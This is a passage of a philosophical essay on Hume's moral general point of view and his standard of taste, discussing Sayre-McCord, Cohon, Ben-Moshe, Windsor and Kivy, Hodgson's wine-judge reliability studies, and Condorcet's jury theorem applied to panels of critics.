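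Sayre-McCord compares the general point of view to the conventions on which Hume based justice. Hume's example was two men rowing a boat, who keep time without promising to because each gains by it if the other does the same (T 3.2.2.10). Sayre-McCord thinks our practice of judging colours by how they look in daylight is similar. It is no accident that we use this standard, but we might well change it if we evolved to see ultraviolet light. So a convention can be one of several possible standards without being arbitrary. Sayre-McCord also keeps Hume's distinction between kindness, which we can describe and warm to without any convention, and justice, which consists in following one. But he thinks even kindness counts as a virtue only within our shared practice of judging character.

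Kawall, defending the ideal observer theory, replies that we can predict what someone who knew everything would approve of without knowing everything ourselves, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without navigating by echoes. Firth was explaining what makes an act right, not recommending that people find out by imagining themselves as the observer. They can go on using ordinary methods, such as talking to someone who may notice their prejudices. Kawall also doubts that the observer would care about facts that seem irrelevant to us, such as the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He cites the commitments of Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933, as good evidence of what an ideal observer would approve of, though she doesn't seem to have considered such remote facts.

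This is a good answer to the claim that we could never know what the observer thinks, since we can be confident that he would condemn torture for fun. But Sayre-McCord was also asking how people can settle a dispute, and knowledge doesn't help with that if nobody can tell who has it. The town's minister and Thomas's sister will each be sure that an all-knowing judge is on their side, and they will probably also disagree about whom to take as a moral example. Kawall suggests that the observer might be virtuous as well as omniscient, but admits that this would require a separate account of virtue. Hume can't use this suggestion, because he needed the point of view to explain what virtue is.

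Sayre-McCord's reading helps Thomas and Luke less. It allows for mistakes about effects, so if the neighbours mistakenly believe that the men corrupt their apprentices, they are wrong by their own standard. But if disgust is one of the effects they should consider under that standard, they may be applying it correctly. The men could argue that the town should change the standard, since people adopted it to settle their conflicts and it gives the two of them no reason to accept its verdict. This is a strong argument for reform, but it doesn't show that the old verdict was false, and a large majority may not care whether two booksellers accept the verdict.

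Sayre-McCord acknowledges that anyone who explains a widely held moral view will probably be explaining one that many of us find inadequate. He replies that a critic who thinks everybody's pleasure and pain should count has to explain why we should care about people for whom we feel nothing. That challenge is fair when the people are remote, but it has less force here, because the neighbours buy books from Thomas and Luke every week and could easily sympathise with them. The neighbours share one another's disgust more strongly than they sympathise with the two men.

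### Was Hume only explaining agreement?

If Cohon is right that Hume wanted only to explain why moral judgements are so uniform, the example of Thomas and Luke is not a problem for Hume. He would be explaining how a town came to agree that Thomas and Luke were vicious without endorsing that judgement, as a historian of medicine might explain how doctors came to agree on bleeding their patients.

Ben-Moshe objects that Hume clearly cared about whether moral judgements are correct, since he wrote of "a right or a wrong taste in morals". This is weak evidence, because the phrase comes from a footnote to a paragraph that suggests the opposite (T 3.2.8.8). Hume claimed there that a character contains "just so much vice or virtue" as everyone places in it, and that we can't be mistaken about this. In the footnote he put off the question of what a wrong taste could be, and added that people's sentiments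 are so uniform that the question hardly matters.

Hume's treatment of the monks is better evidence that he was also justifying some judgements. Whole communities had admired fasting and celibacy for centuries, but Hume went beyond recording their approval and said that "men of sense" reject these practices when they judge without superstition (EPM 9.3). *What's Wrong with Monkish Virtues?* nevertheless argues that Hume ultimately let consensus decide disputed cases, so that a trait's usefulness matters only by influencing what people come to think of it. This reading fits the paragraph on infallible opinion. But a monastery can have a consensus too, so Hume would need a reason to prefer the consensus of a larger or better-informed group.

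If each community's consensus is final, homosexuality could be a vice in Edinburgh but not in ancient Athens. Radcliffe (2008), in *Reason, Morality, and Hume's “Active Principles”*, finds something like this in Cohon's account. She thinks that Hume, as Cohon reads him, has ways of checking moral feelings but ends up with a kind of relativism about virtue and vice.

Hume commented on the Athenian case in *A Dialogue*, a short piece that he published with the moral *Enquiry*. He called the "Greek loves" blameable, but traced them to "a very innocent cause", the Greeks' habit of exercising together. He added that the Greeks recommended them, absurdly in his view, as a source of friendship and fidelity, which all nations value. So Hume thought that the Greeks and the British agreed about what is valuable and disagreed about what these relationships lead to. That is a question of fact, and Hume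 could have got it wrong, just as a whole nation can. If Thomas and Luke's relationship produces friendship and fidelity, his reason for dismissing the Greek view fails.

### Agreement through conversation

Taylor (2002), in *Hume on the Standard of Virtue*, argues that Hume's theory in the *Enquiry* is better than the one in the *Treatise*, which she thinks doesn't explain why feelings that conform to the standard of virtue should count as moral judgements. She argues that in the *Enquiry* Hume required people to have certain virtues of good judgement, paid attention to the history of the norms that govern these virtues, and connected moral authority with public debate. On her reading, people build the common point of view by talking and arguing, rather than by relying on the responses of one person's circle.

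Hume wrote that the more we converse with people, the more familiar we become with general moral distinctions (EPM 5.42). He also wrote that the "intercourse of sentiments" in conversation makes us form a general standard. Taylor takes this to mean that conversation produces the standard. Ben-Moshe points out that Hume may instead have meant that we form the standard because we want to be able to exchange our sentiments. Similarly, if my desire for ice cream makes me go to the ice cream parlour every Saturday, the ice cream is my aim and the visit is how I get it.

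Whatever Hume meant, conversation could do the town a lot of good. Neighbours who talked about their disgust might ask where it came from, and some might find that they had learned it only from the pulpit. But Thomas and Luke, who know most about the relationship, can't take part openly without risking their lives. If the standard is whatever people actually agree on, the town is right to condemn the men until it changes its mind. Even then, it would have no reason to say it had been wrong.

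Taylor's reading doesn't have to lead to this. Ben-Moshe suggests that conversation may be how people try to reach a correct standard, not what makes it correct. In that case, an agreement that depends on frightening some people into silence is not final. But then we need to know what standard people are trying to reach.

### Moral feeling that approves of itself

At the end of the *Treatise*, Hume also suggested that the sense of morals grows stronger when it examines its own sources and can approve of them as "great and good" (T 3.3.6.3). He thought his theory had an advantage over Hutcheson's here. If moral approval is just an instinct, we may obey it, but its origin gives us nothing further to admire. If it comes from an extensive sympathy with mankind, we can approve of its source as well as of the approval itself. Korsgaard's reading bases the authority of morality on this kind of reflection.

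Hume applied the test to moral feeling as a whole, but we could apply it to one feeling at a time. Suppose a neighbour asks himself why he condemns cruelty, and traces the feeling to concern for its victims. He will probably be glad to have it. If he asks himself why he condemns Thomas and Luke, he may find only that he learned his disgust from his parents, who had learned it from theirs. He has much less reason to be proud of that, so reflection could lead him to decide that he and the rest of the town were mistaken.

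Reflection could also leave him satisfied with his disgust. He might conclude that it protects decent families, and thank his parents for passing it on. We can't say that he has reflected badly without some other standard, since his own approval is supposed to be the test. By that test, the town would be mistaken only if its people would in fact disown their disgust on reflection.

### Ben-Moshe's two stages

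Ben-Moshe tries to combine an ideal standard with a method that people can use. His spectators first sympathise with some of the people in some of the circles of the person being judged, and then pool what they have learned. The first stage makes their reactions calmer and less partial, and almost anyone can complete it, so Ben-Moshe does not need the rare, highly qualified critics of Hume's essay on taste.

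In the second stage, the spectators aim to know fully how the person's traits affect everybody in all of the circles, and to sympathize without bias from their own positions. Ben-Moshe models this partly on how Hume's critics jointly set a standard. The spectators' verdict is correct because they would reach it with full knowledge and no bias, not because they actually agree on it.

Ben-Moshe's observer needs to know much less than Firth's, which partly answers Sayre-McCord's objection. Ben-Moshe also explains who may join the conversation and what would count as finishing it, filling gaps he finds in Taylor's version.

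Ben-Moshe also tries to answer a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why anyone who thinks that our responses create value should care about idealised responses. We trust a measurement made in good light because the object has a size whether or not we look at it, and good light helps us find out what it is. But if a person's virtue is nothing apart from our approval, there is no independent fact for better-informed approval to get closer to. Ben-Moshe replies that people already treat their verdicts on character as fallible and try to improve them by learning more, and that the ideal only extends this practice. Since the first verdict was based on sympathy, he thinks it reasonable to base the final one on improved sympathy.

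This reply works well for ignorance. If I praise the lawyer and then hear how he treats his clerks, I will admit that I spoke too soon. The reply is less convincing for bias, because people don't always regard their partiality as a fault. A man who feels more for his neighbours than for Thomas and Luke may think that he should.

Ben-Moshe says that his account has a clear criterion of success, but the criterion is clear only in principle. A group can't tell when it has heard from every circle, and two groups that stop early may each believe that they are nearly finished. In the meantime, he thinks, we can use the provisional standards from the first stage. He also concedes that Hume's point about conversation in the *Enquiry* was that it helps people settle general standards of virtue, not verdicts on particular individuals. The *Enquiry* therefore supports his reconstruction less than it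 may seem to.

Ben-Moshe's method would do more for Thomas and Luke than the neighbour's solitary attempt. If Thomas's sister and Luke's friends could speak safely, the spectators would learn how happy and how frightened the men are. But the thirty neighbours also belong to the men's circles, so a complete and unbiased account would include their disgust. Ben-Moshe expects the spectators to discover which members of a circle are biased, but gives them no rule for what to do next. Unless they may discount displeasure that comes from bias, they must still count a loss of 2 for each neighbour.

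### Which displeasures should count?

Swanton supplies such a rule when she replies to Cohon that disgust born of prejudice has no authority. She also thinks that Cohon confuses two claims. Hume held that virtue exists only because creatures like us respond to it with feeling. It doesn't follow that a trait is a virtue because people approve of it, even from the common point of view. For Swanton, a trait is a virtue because of features such as its usefulness, and the common point of view helps us to notice these features by removing some of our biases. A whole town can miss them, so she can easily say that the town is mistaken. But her account gives the general point of view a smaller role than most readers do, because it only helps us to judge well and doesn't set the standard of good judgement.

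Swanton's rule covers disgust that has a discreditable source, but some neighbours might still feel disgust after losing all their false beliefs. In *Effects on the Mind as Objects of Reasoning*, Bohlin (2014) describes Peter, Paul and Simon eating fermented herring, a dish from northern Sweden. Paul and Simon love it, and can argue sensibly about whether this year's is too salty. Peter can't stand it, and no argument will change his mind, although he has made no mistake. Bohlin holds that reasoning can settle a question of taste or morals only among people who share certain feelings, and that Hume thought nearly all human beings share the feelings that morality requires.

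A neighbour whose disgust doesn't rest on any false belief is in Peter's position, but Peter doesn't conclude that Paul is a bad man. Hume could explain why Peter shouldn't, because in the *Enquiry* he required moral language to rest on a shared feeling (EPM 9.5). Like ambition, disgust at homosexuality fails this requirement, since Thomas and Luke don't feel it, and neither did many Athenians. A neighbour who says that the men disgust him speaks only for himself, but if he calls them vicious, he claims that anyone who considered the matter fairly would agree. He could support that claim only by showing that they do some harm.

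This seems to be Hume's best answer. It lets us call the whole town mistaken without appealing to an all-knowing judge, and it doesn't depend on the number of neighbours. But Hume could not give it without changing his theory, because he also counted being immediately agreeable to others as a merit. Wit is one of his examples, and people don't all laugh at the same jokes. If only shared feelings can make a trait a virtue or a vice, wit may not count as a virtue, just as the neighbours' disgust doesn't make a trait a vice. He could say that a dull man is merely poor company while a cruel man is wicked, and allow for differences in taste only about the lesser kind of fault. That would be a sensible distinction, but Hume thought the difference between moral virtues and other admirable qualities was largely a matter of words (EPM App4).

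## What makes someone a true judge of taste?

Peter and his friends could disagree about fermented herring without anyone making a mistake, but Hume didn't think all differences of taste are like that. In "Of the Standard of Taste" he described the true judge, whose reactions to poems and paintings deserve more weight than other people's.

Hume believed that art pleases people according to principles that are "nearly, if not entirely the same in all men" (ST 23). Defects in a person often keep these principles from taking effect, as a fever spoils the palate. To be free of these defects, a judge needs delicacy, practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense.

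### Delicacy and the two wine tasters

Hume observed that everybody claims to have delicacy, so he defined it with a story that Sancho Panza tells in *Don Quixote* (ST 14–15). Two of Sancho's kinsmen give their opinion of a hogshead, or large cask, of wine that is supposed to be excellent. One tastes it, thinks it over and calls it good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also calls it good, but notices a taste of iron. People laugh at them both. Then someone empties the cask and finds an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

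For Hume, a person has delicacy of taste when nothing escapes them and they can perceive every ingredient in a mixture (ST 16). Someone without it responds only to the "grosser and more palpable qualities" of a thing (ST 23). Anyone can taste strong flavours, so a fair test uses a mixture of small amounts of several ingredients (ST 17).

By this definition, neither kinsman has perfect delicacy, because one misses the iron and the other misses the leather in the same cask. Together they detect both flavours, which is one reason to consult several judges, although a bystander who heard the two reports might reasonably have thought they undermined each other.

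The key shows that there was leather and iron in the cask, so the people who laughed were wrong. But it doesn't show that the wine was good, though both kinsmen said so. Nor does it show that a taste of leather is a fault, and some drinkers enjoy it. If one kinsman had said that the leather improved the wine, the key would have supported him just as well.

Hume introduced this difficulty himself, because the kinsmen in Cervantes's novel only report what they can taste. Christopher MacLachlan's *Hume and the Standard of Taste* lists other changes Hume made to the story. In the original, one kinsman touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, the other only sniffs it, and nobody ridicules them. Hume made the tasting more ordinary and added the ridicule. MacLachlan thinks he did this to shift attention from the sharpness of the kinsmen's senses to the relation between their taste and other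 people's.

Delicacy in the arts also takes more than sharp senses. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that the "ingredients" of a poem are not in it in the way that iron is in wine. A reader sees marks on a page and has to imagine the rest. If a character in a novel breaks a promise made two hundred pages earlier, only a reader who remembers the promise will notice. On Windsor's reading, the judge must also respond to what he notices with pleasure or displeasure. A chemist could measure the iron in the wine exactly without feeling any displeasure at it. So we would have to check both that a judge notices a detail and that it affects him as it should, and the key helps only with the first.

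### What plays the part of the key

In criticism, Hume's equivalent of the key is a general rule of art. These rules are observations about what has pleased people "in all countries and in all ages" (ST 9), and critics draw them from works that everyone already accepts as models. Hume gave few examples, but in the moral *Enquiry* he mentioned that painters and sculptors must balance their figures, because an unbalanced figure suggests falling and pain (EPM 6.28).

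He also explained how a good critic could use such a rule to silence a bad one (ST 16). Suppose a collector admires a marble dancer and feels nothing wrong with it, but a sculptor thinks it leans slightly too far. She states the rule about balance and shows him a crude plaster figure that seems about to topple, and he winces. She then uses a plumb line to show him that the dancer has the same fault to a lesser degree. According to Hume, the collector must now conclude that he lacks the delicacy to feel it. The argument has some force against him because it starts from his own reaction to the plaster figure.

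In this example, the plumb line, like the key, shows that the feature is there. The rule connects the feature with displeasure, which the key could not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a possible matching rule for wine, that an aftertaste of iron or leather reduces the pleasure of an otherwise good wine. Sancho's kinsmen needed this rule as well as the key to justify their whole verdict. But knowing the rule would give a drinker only a belief about how the wine will probably affect people. He would still have to taste it to feel anything.

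MacLachlan notices another difference. The kinsmen were in a minority, and the key proved the majority wrong. A rule of art describes what most people have felt, so it seems better suited to silencing an eccentric than to defending a critic who sees what everyone else has missed. Hume can partly answer this, because people can agree on a rule and still overlook a case of it. The sculptor may be the only person in the city who objects to the dancer, yet nearly everyone would wince at the plaster figure.

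But the collector doesn't have to give in. Hume wrote that if the faults critics found in the Italian poet Ariosto are found to please, "they cannot be faults" (ST 9), and the critics must change their rule. So the collector could reply that the lean makes the dancer look as if she is moving. Windsor accepts that a rule gives only a defeasible reason, one that other considerations can defeat. He thinks a disciple's outstretched hand in Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus* is too large, but he wouldn't apply the same rule of proportion to a cubist painting. So a rule can settle a dispute only if both parties agree that it applies.

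Even a rule that clearly applies covers only one feature of a work. Windsor thinks this is why Hume made the true judges, rather than the rules, his standard. Someone who notices the large hand has learned very little about how good the painting is. To decide that, he must weigh the hand against everything else in the picture, which takes more than a sharp eye.

### Practice and comparison

By practice Hume meant frequent study of one particular kind of beauty. A beginner's feeling is "obscure and confused", and at most he can say, hesitantly, that the work as a whole is beautiful or ugly (ST 18). An experienced judge has a distinct response to each part. Hume also wanted the judge to return to the same work, because a first reading involves "a flutter or hurry of thought" and because some showy writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome (ST 19).

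To check a critic's practice, we could ask how many works of the kind he has studied and whether he can say which parts of this one succeed. His answers might mislead us, since people can pick up reviewers' vocabulary without feeling what the reviewers felt. We would learn more by asking for his verdict again after a second look, though some respected critics would refuse. Windsor mentions Clement Greenberg, an American art critic famous for judging paintings without practising with them first. Greenberg had looked at a great many other paintings, but Hume thought that any important work needs more than one look.

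A judge learns how much praise a work deserves by comparing it with others. Hume thought that even the coarsest painting has some brightness and some likeness to its subject, and would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration (ST 20). The example is condescending, but anybody who has heard only one violinist is in the same position. A critic who hasn't compared enough works will admire "the most frivolous beauties" (ST 23). We can find out which works he knows and ask him to rank several of them in pairs. If he prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, he has no consistent ranking.

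Comparison can spoil pleasures as well as rank them. Hume said that very inferior work "gives pain" to someone who knows the best of its kind, so a ballad that delights a villager may pain a critic. It isn't obvious why the critic's pain should count for more than the villager's delight. Hume's best answer would be that the villager would come to agree with the critic if he heard better music. We could test that prediction by playing him some. Hume's essay "The Sceptic" suggests that the villager's taste would take some time to change. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume wrote that nobody could convince a man unused to Italian music that a Scottish tune isn't better.

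Windsor, following the philosopher Peter Jones, treats practice and comparison as procedures for improving taste rather than traits. This explains why Hume could not rely on them alone, since someone with no ear for music may attend many concerts and learn only which pieces other people applaud.

### The critic as "a man in general"

A prejudiced critic lets something other than the work affect his reaction, such as his friendship or rivalry with the author. Hume wrote that when an author addresses the public, the critic must consider himself "as a man in general" and forget, if he can, his "individual being" and "peculiar circumstances" (ST 21). But if an orator addressed a particular audience, the critic must put himself in that audience's situation. A modern reader of a speech to the Athenians should allow for what the Athenians feared and believed. Otherwise he will condemn the speaker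 for things that made sense to the audience.

These demands make prejudice hard to test. An editor could remove the author's name and see whether the critic's opinion changes, which would expose friendship or spite toward the author. But a critic who doesn't know who wrote a speech, or when, can't imagine himself among its audience. The editor would have to hide the author's identity but reveal the occasion, and a well-read critic might guess the author from the occasion.

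In *Hume's standard of taste* (1967), the American philosopher Peter Kivy compared the critic who becomes "a man in general" to the impartial spectator of Hume's moral theory. Babich (2019) reprinted the article in *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*. The critic closely resembles the moral judge, since both set aside their own interests and imagine themselves in a position that isn't theirs. An orator's audience, the people the speech was meant to affect, even resembles the narrow circle.

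The moral judge and the critic both take up another point of view, but they respond differently from there. The moral judge sympathises with the people in the circle and approves of a trait because of the good it does them. The critic puts himself in the audience's place so that the speech can have its proper effect on him. His admiration doesn't come from sharing the Athenians' enjoyment by sympathy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we don't come to like a poem by learning that it pleases other people. Hume also expected more of the critic when his feelings didn't follow. The moral judge could correct his language instead, but the critic had to impose "a proper violence on his imagination" until the work affected him differently (ST 21).

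Windsor doubts that critics always judge better by forgetting themselves. The best judge of a work may be someone who shares the author's manners and opinions and is disposed to enjoy that kind of work. A lifelong churchgoer may hear more in a hymn than "a man in general" could. Hume could reply that the critic can imagine himself in the congregation, but the critic would then be trying to imitate a response the churchgoer already has.

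Hume relied on good sense to keep prejudice in check (ST 22). A critic also needs it to see whether the parts of a work fit together, since in the best art they depend on each other and he has to hold them all in mind. He needs it to know what a work is for, since eloquence aims to persuade, history to instruct and poetry to please. He also needs it to follow the reasoning of characters in a play, who have to reason and act as such people would. A critic without good sense might love the speeches in a tragedy and never notice that the hero has no motive for the murder.

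Good sense is easy enough to test outside the arts, for instance by how well someone follows an argument. Hume thought a sensible man with experience of an art can almost always judge its beauty. This seems too optimistic, because plenty of intelligent people have read a lot of poetry at school and remained indifferent to it. Good sense may be necessary for judging a tragedy, but it can't make up for a lack of delicacy.

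### Does Hume argue in a circle?

Hume appears to say that good works are the ones good critics approve of. This is circular if we can recognise good critics only by their approval of good works. Kivy examined how much of Hume's theory this circle damages. He decided that it affects the requirements of practice and comparison, because Hume defined them as the study of "beauty" and of degrees of "excellence", and we must know what is beautiful before we can tell whether someone has studied it. But good sense and fairness avoid the circle, because people need them in all sorts of activities and we can recognise them in someone who has never looked at a picture.

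Kivy thought that delicacy, too, can be identified without circularity. He relied on Hume's 1741 essay "Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion", which connects delicate taste with delicacy of passion, a tendency to react strongly to the events of one's life. If the two usually go together, we can pick out people with delicate taste by how they react to good and bad news. Windsor objects that Hume recommended cultivating a delicate taste as a remedy for delicate passions, which would be odd advice if people with such passions usually had delicate taste already. Windsor seems to be right, since someone who reacts strongly to events may still have poor taste in art.

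Windsor has a better way to defend delicacy. Some works have pleased people across many countries and centuries, and we can know this without first deciding who the true judges are. We draw the rules of art from those works and use the rules to identify people who notice small beauties and faults. We can then trust those people's opinions of other works. If he is right, the reasoning isn't circular, because it runs from the lasting works to the rules and then to the judges. But it depends heavily on how reliable a sign of merit lasting admiration is.

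Windsor also disagrees with Kivy about practice and comparison. Hume used "beauty" for any degree of artistic merit, and allowed that even vulgar ballads have a little. A critic who knew only masterpieces would also be badly prepared to say how bad a bad work is. If practice and comparison require only a large and varied acquaintance with an art, we can check whether a critic has them by looking at his library or his concert tickets.

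Jeffrey Wieand, another commentator whom Windsor discusses, argues that even if the circle prevents us from finding the true judges, they might still exist, and their verdicts might still settle which works are beautiful. Windsor replies that we would then have no reason to believe that there is a standard. Such a standard would also be useless to the collector and the sculptor, who want to know which of them is right.

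Hume himself asked where true judges are to be found and how to distinguish them from pretenders, and he admitted that these questions are "embarrassing" (ST 24). He answered that they are "questions of fact, not of sentiment" (ST 25). People may argue for a long time about whether a particular critic has good sense and is free from prejudice, but they should produce evidence, as they would for any other question of fact. He also claimed that everyone agrees that a person with these qualities is valuable.

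Hume held that whether a critic has the five qualities is a question of fact, but that the claim that they are good qualities rests on a feeling he thought everyone shares. Kivy suspected that this only moves the problem from judging art to judging critics, since to say that someone has "good sense" is to praise him as well as describe him. People who disagree about what to praise in a poem may also disagree about what to praise in a critic.

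Hume gave his readers a reason to share this suspicion. He pointed out at the start of the essay that everyone praises elegance and blames affectation, because the words themselves convey praise and blame, but that critics disagree when they turn to particular works (ST 2). "Good sense" and "delicacy" also convey praise. People may all agree that a critic should have good sense, and still disagree about whether a critic who dislikes all modern painting has it.

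Hume's account avoids this trap where he replaced the words of praise with something we can observe. He described delicacy as the ability to detect small ingredients in a mixture, and we can find out who has that ability without admiring it. This leaves open whether critics need it, and people don't all give the same answer for every art. Windsor suggests that a listener may best appreciate some kinds of dance music when too drunk to have much good sense. He also cites Víctor Durà-Vilà's argument that a critic sometimes needs courage, which isn't on Hume's list, to defend a work against the prejudices of the day. These examples give us reason to adjust the list for different arts, but not to ignore delicacy in someone who judges wine.

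### How steady are expert palates?

If it is a question of fact whether somebody is a good judge of wine, we should be able to investigate it. Robert Hodgson did so at a large American wine competition. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he had taught oceanography and statistics and owned a winery in California, and he wondered how a wine like his could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. He had a stake in the answer, but his method made it unlikely that this would affect the results.

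Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, reported on judging from 2005 to 2008. Each year, between 65 and 70 expert judges worked in panels of four. Each panel tasted 30 wines, including three glasses from the same bottle. A perfectly consistent judge would have given those three glasses the same score.

Only about one judge in ten kept the three marks for the same wine within a single medal group, such as silver. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine marks ranging from bronze to gold. Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. This may be because a single fault, such as a taste of leather, can be enough to reject a wine, whereas a judge who awards a gold has to consider all of the wine's qualities.

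Sancho's kinsmen didn't face this sort of test. The key confirmed what they had detected in the wine, but not their opinion of how good it was. Hodgson tested that kind of opinion without needing to know which wines were good, so his test also avoids the circle. If a judge gives one glass a bronze and another from the same bottle a gold, he must have been wrong at least once, whatever the wine deserved.

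A judge can be consistent, however, without being able to tell good wine from bad. One who gave every wine a silver medal would agree with himself every time. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, therefore used weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance and treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose, to simplify, that a judge gives a medal to half the wines and nothing to the rest. If he did this by tossing a coin, he would agree with himself half the time. If he actually agrees with himself 85 percent of the time, his kappa is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7, which Hodgson suggested as the mark of an expert. Fewer than 30 percent of the judges reached it in both his study and a similar one by Richard Gawel and Peter Godden.

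*Are wine competitions reliable?* (Goode, 2009) quotes another of Hodgson's analyses, which covered 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three of them, 47 percent won a gold medal somewhere, and 84 percent of those gold medallists also went without any award at another competition. The 84 percent figure is weaker evidence of randomness than it seems, because a wine that entered many competitions had many chances to miss an award. If a gold medallist entered four other competitions, and each overlooked it 37 percent of the time, its chance of missing out at least once would be 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84 percent. A 37 percent miss rate is still poor, though better than the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

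A judge at the California State Fair competition, replying to Hodgson in *wine competitions are they a hoax*, admitted that judges are fallible and said that a series of 30 or more wines is a lot to ask of one person, which is why competitions use panels. Hume would have sympathised, because he thought that anyone testing the effect of a beautiful thing must choose a proper time and place, and needs "perfect serenity of mind" and attention to the object (ST 10). In his story, Sancho's kinsmen also reflect before they speak. A judge tasting a twenty-eighth wine is not in that state, so Hodgson's results may be due more to the conditions of competitions than to the judges' palates.

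The results still count against part of what Hume said. He claimed that with enough practice, the organ of taste can judge any work "without danger of mistake" (ST 18), and that men of delicate taste are "easily to be distinguished in society" (ST 27). The competition's organisers chose people they considered experts, and most of them could not reliably repeat their own marks. Passing Hodgson's test would not be enough to make someone a true judge either, since a man who loved sugar could get a kappa of 1 by always giving gold to the sweetest wines and nothing to the rest.

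## What is the joint verdict of true judges, and which disagreements does it leave open?

Hume wrote that the "joint verdict" of true judges, rather than the verdict of a single critic, is "the true standard of taste and beauty" (ST 23). A wine judge who always prefers the sweetest glass does less harm on a panel whose other members don't share his weakness. Early in the essay, Hume said that people naturally look for a rule that would reconcile their different feelings, or at least for "a decision" that confirms one feeling and condemns another (ST 6), and the joint verdict is his candidate for that decision.

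Hume didn't say whether a joint verdict requires all the judges to agree or only a majority, or whether they should talk to one another first. The word "verdict" doesn't settle this, since in his day an English jury had to be unanimous and a Scottish criminal jury could decide by a majority.

Ben-Moshe finds two stages in the essay. Each critic first has to qualify as a judge, and then the judges share their assessments, or somebody else compares them. He presumes that Hume wanted several judges because nobody can fully meet the conditions alone. Since Hume asked for a joint verdict, one qualified judge's reaction isn't enough to give us the standard. Hume also named no goal for the judges' discussion, so we can't tell when they have finished.

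### Four ways to combine three verdicts

The choice of method can change the result. Suppose Margaret, Duncan and Isobel all have good claims to the five qualities of a true judge, and they must award a prize to one of three poems. They mark each poem out of ten.

| | Elegy | Satire | Ode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Duncan | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Isobel | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |

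If the winner has to be every judge's favourite, no poem wins. If a majority is enough, the elegy wins by two votes to one. If the judges average their marks, the satire wins, although it is nobody's favourite. Suppose they talk before deciding. Isobel shows the others that some lines in the ode, which they had thought clumsy, follow a Greek metre. They reread the poem, hear the pattern and raise their marks from 5 to 9, which makes the ode everyone's favourite.

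Each method has a drawback. Under unanimity, one eccentric judge can prevent any verdict. A majority vote does not reflect how much Isobel dislikes the elegy. Averaging does, but only if the judges use the marks in the same way. If Isobel had given the elegy 6, it would still have been her least favourite, but it would have won with an average of 7.3. So a judge can keep a poem from winning by marking more harshly than her colleagues.

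Discussion fits best with the rest of the essay. Hume thought that many people have only "a faint and dubious perception of beauty" when left to themselves, but can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out (ST 27). Margaret and Duncan were in that position with the ode. But in a discussion, a confident judge may persuade the others of something that isn't there. Isobel's evidence was good because the others could check it by rereading the lines.

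The verdict may also take much longer than one meeting. Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares Hume's critics to judges in certain common law traditions, where a court decides the case in front of it and later courts may follow, refine or overrule the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also holds that the standard is the consensus of qualified judges over time and from several cultures, not the verdict of contemporary critics. That could explain why Hume gave no voting rule, since no vote is final while new judges can still join. But Margaret's committee has to award its prize this year, so it can only estimate what the lasting verdict will be.

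### Does the verdict make the poem good?

The claim that the joint verdict is the standard could mean that the ode's merit consists in the judges' approval, or only that their approval is the best evidence of its merit. The judges could all be wrong only on the second reading. Suppose the three of them read the ode on a hot afternoon after forty other poems, and each gives it 4. On the first reading the ode is a poor poem, but on the second the judges have probably made a mistake.

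Hume's essay supports both readings. He called the verdict the standard, and wrote that beauty and deformity "belong entirely to the sentiment" (ST 16), which suggests that the ode has no beauty for the judges to detect. But in the same paragraph he wrote that certain qualities in objects are "fitted by nature" to produce these feelings. He also wrote that when a critic lacks serenity or attention, "our experiment will be fallacious" (ST 10), which implies that there is something for the experiment to get wrong.

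The passages are consistent if a good poem is fitted to please people who have sound faculties and read it in good conditions. Beauty then depends on how human beings respond, but not on how a particular group responded on one occasion. Faultless judges in perfect conditions would be right by definition, while an actual committee's verdict is only evidence of what those judges would feel.

### How much is a majority worth?

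If the judges' verdicts are evidence, we can calculate how much better several judges are than one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose five judges decide whether a poem is good, each is right 70 percent of the time, and none influences another. The majority is right whenever at least three judges are.

| Judges who are right | Calculation | Probability |
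|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.7⁵ | 0.168 |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 | 0.360 |
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² | 0.309 |
| At least three | | 0.837 |

The majority is right about 84 percent of the time, although no judge on the panel is right more than 70 percent of the time. Adding more judges of the same quality makes the majority more accurate. All five judges are right in about 17 percent of cases and all wrong in about 0.2 percent, so a unanimous verdict is right nearly 99 times in 100. But the five agree in only about one case in six, so a panel that required unanimity would usually give no verdict.

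The theorem depends on each judge being right more often than not. If each were right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of five would be right about 32 percent of the time, and adding more judges would lower that figure further. Hume thought that most people have some defect of taste, so he had good reason not to take a vote of the general public.

The judges' errors must also be independent. If all five always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same teacher, the panel is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single judge. If they judge independently half the time and otherwise all repeat the opinion of one respected colleague, the panel is right about 77 percent of the time.

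Hume's account of how good taste spreads makes it unlikely that judges' verdicts are fully independent. He thought that critics with delicate taste gain an "ascendant" over other people, and that everyone who comes to admire a real poet converts someone else (ST 27). A thousand converts may therefore provide little more evidence than the critic who converted the first of them. Discussion also makes judges less independent, though it lets them share what they have noticed. A sensible committee would record its members' marks before and after discussion, so that it could see whether people changed their minds because of something in the poem or because of who was speaking.

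Condorcet's calculation assumes a right answer that doesn't depend on the panel's vote. If the committee's verdict made the ode good, its majority would be right every time, and it would be pointless to ask how often each member was right. So the theorem supports relying on several judges only if their verdict is evidence of a work's quality. It also doesn't apply where there is no right answer, and Hume thought that some disagreements about taste have none.

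### Do true judges ever disagree?

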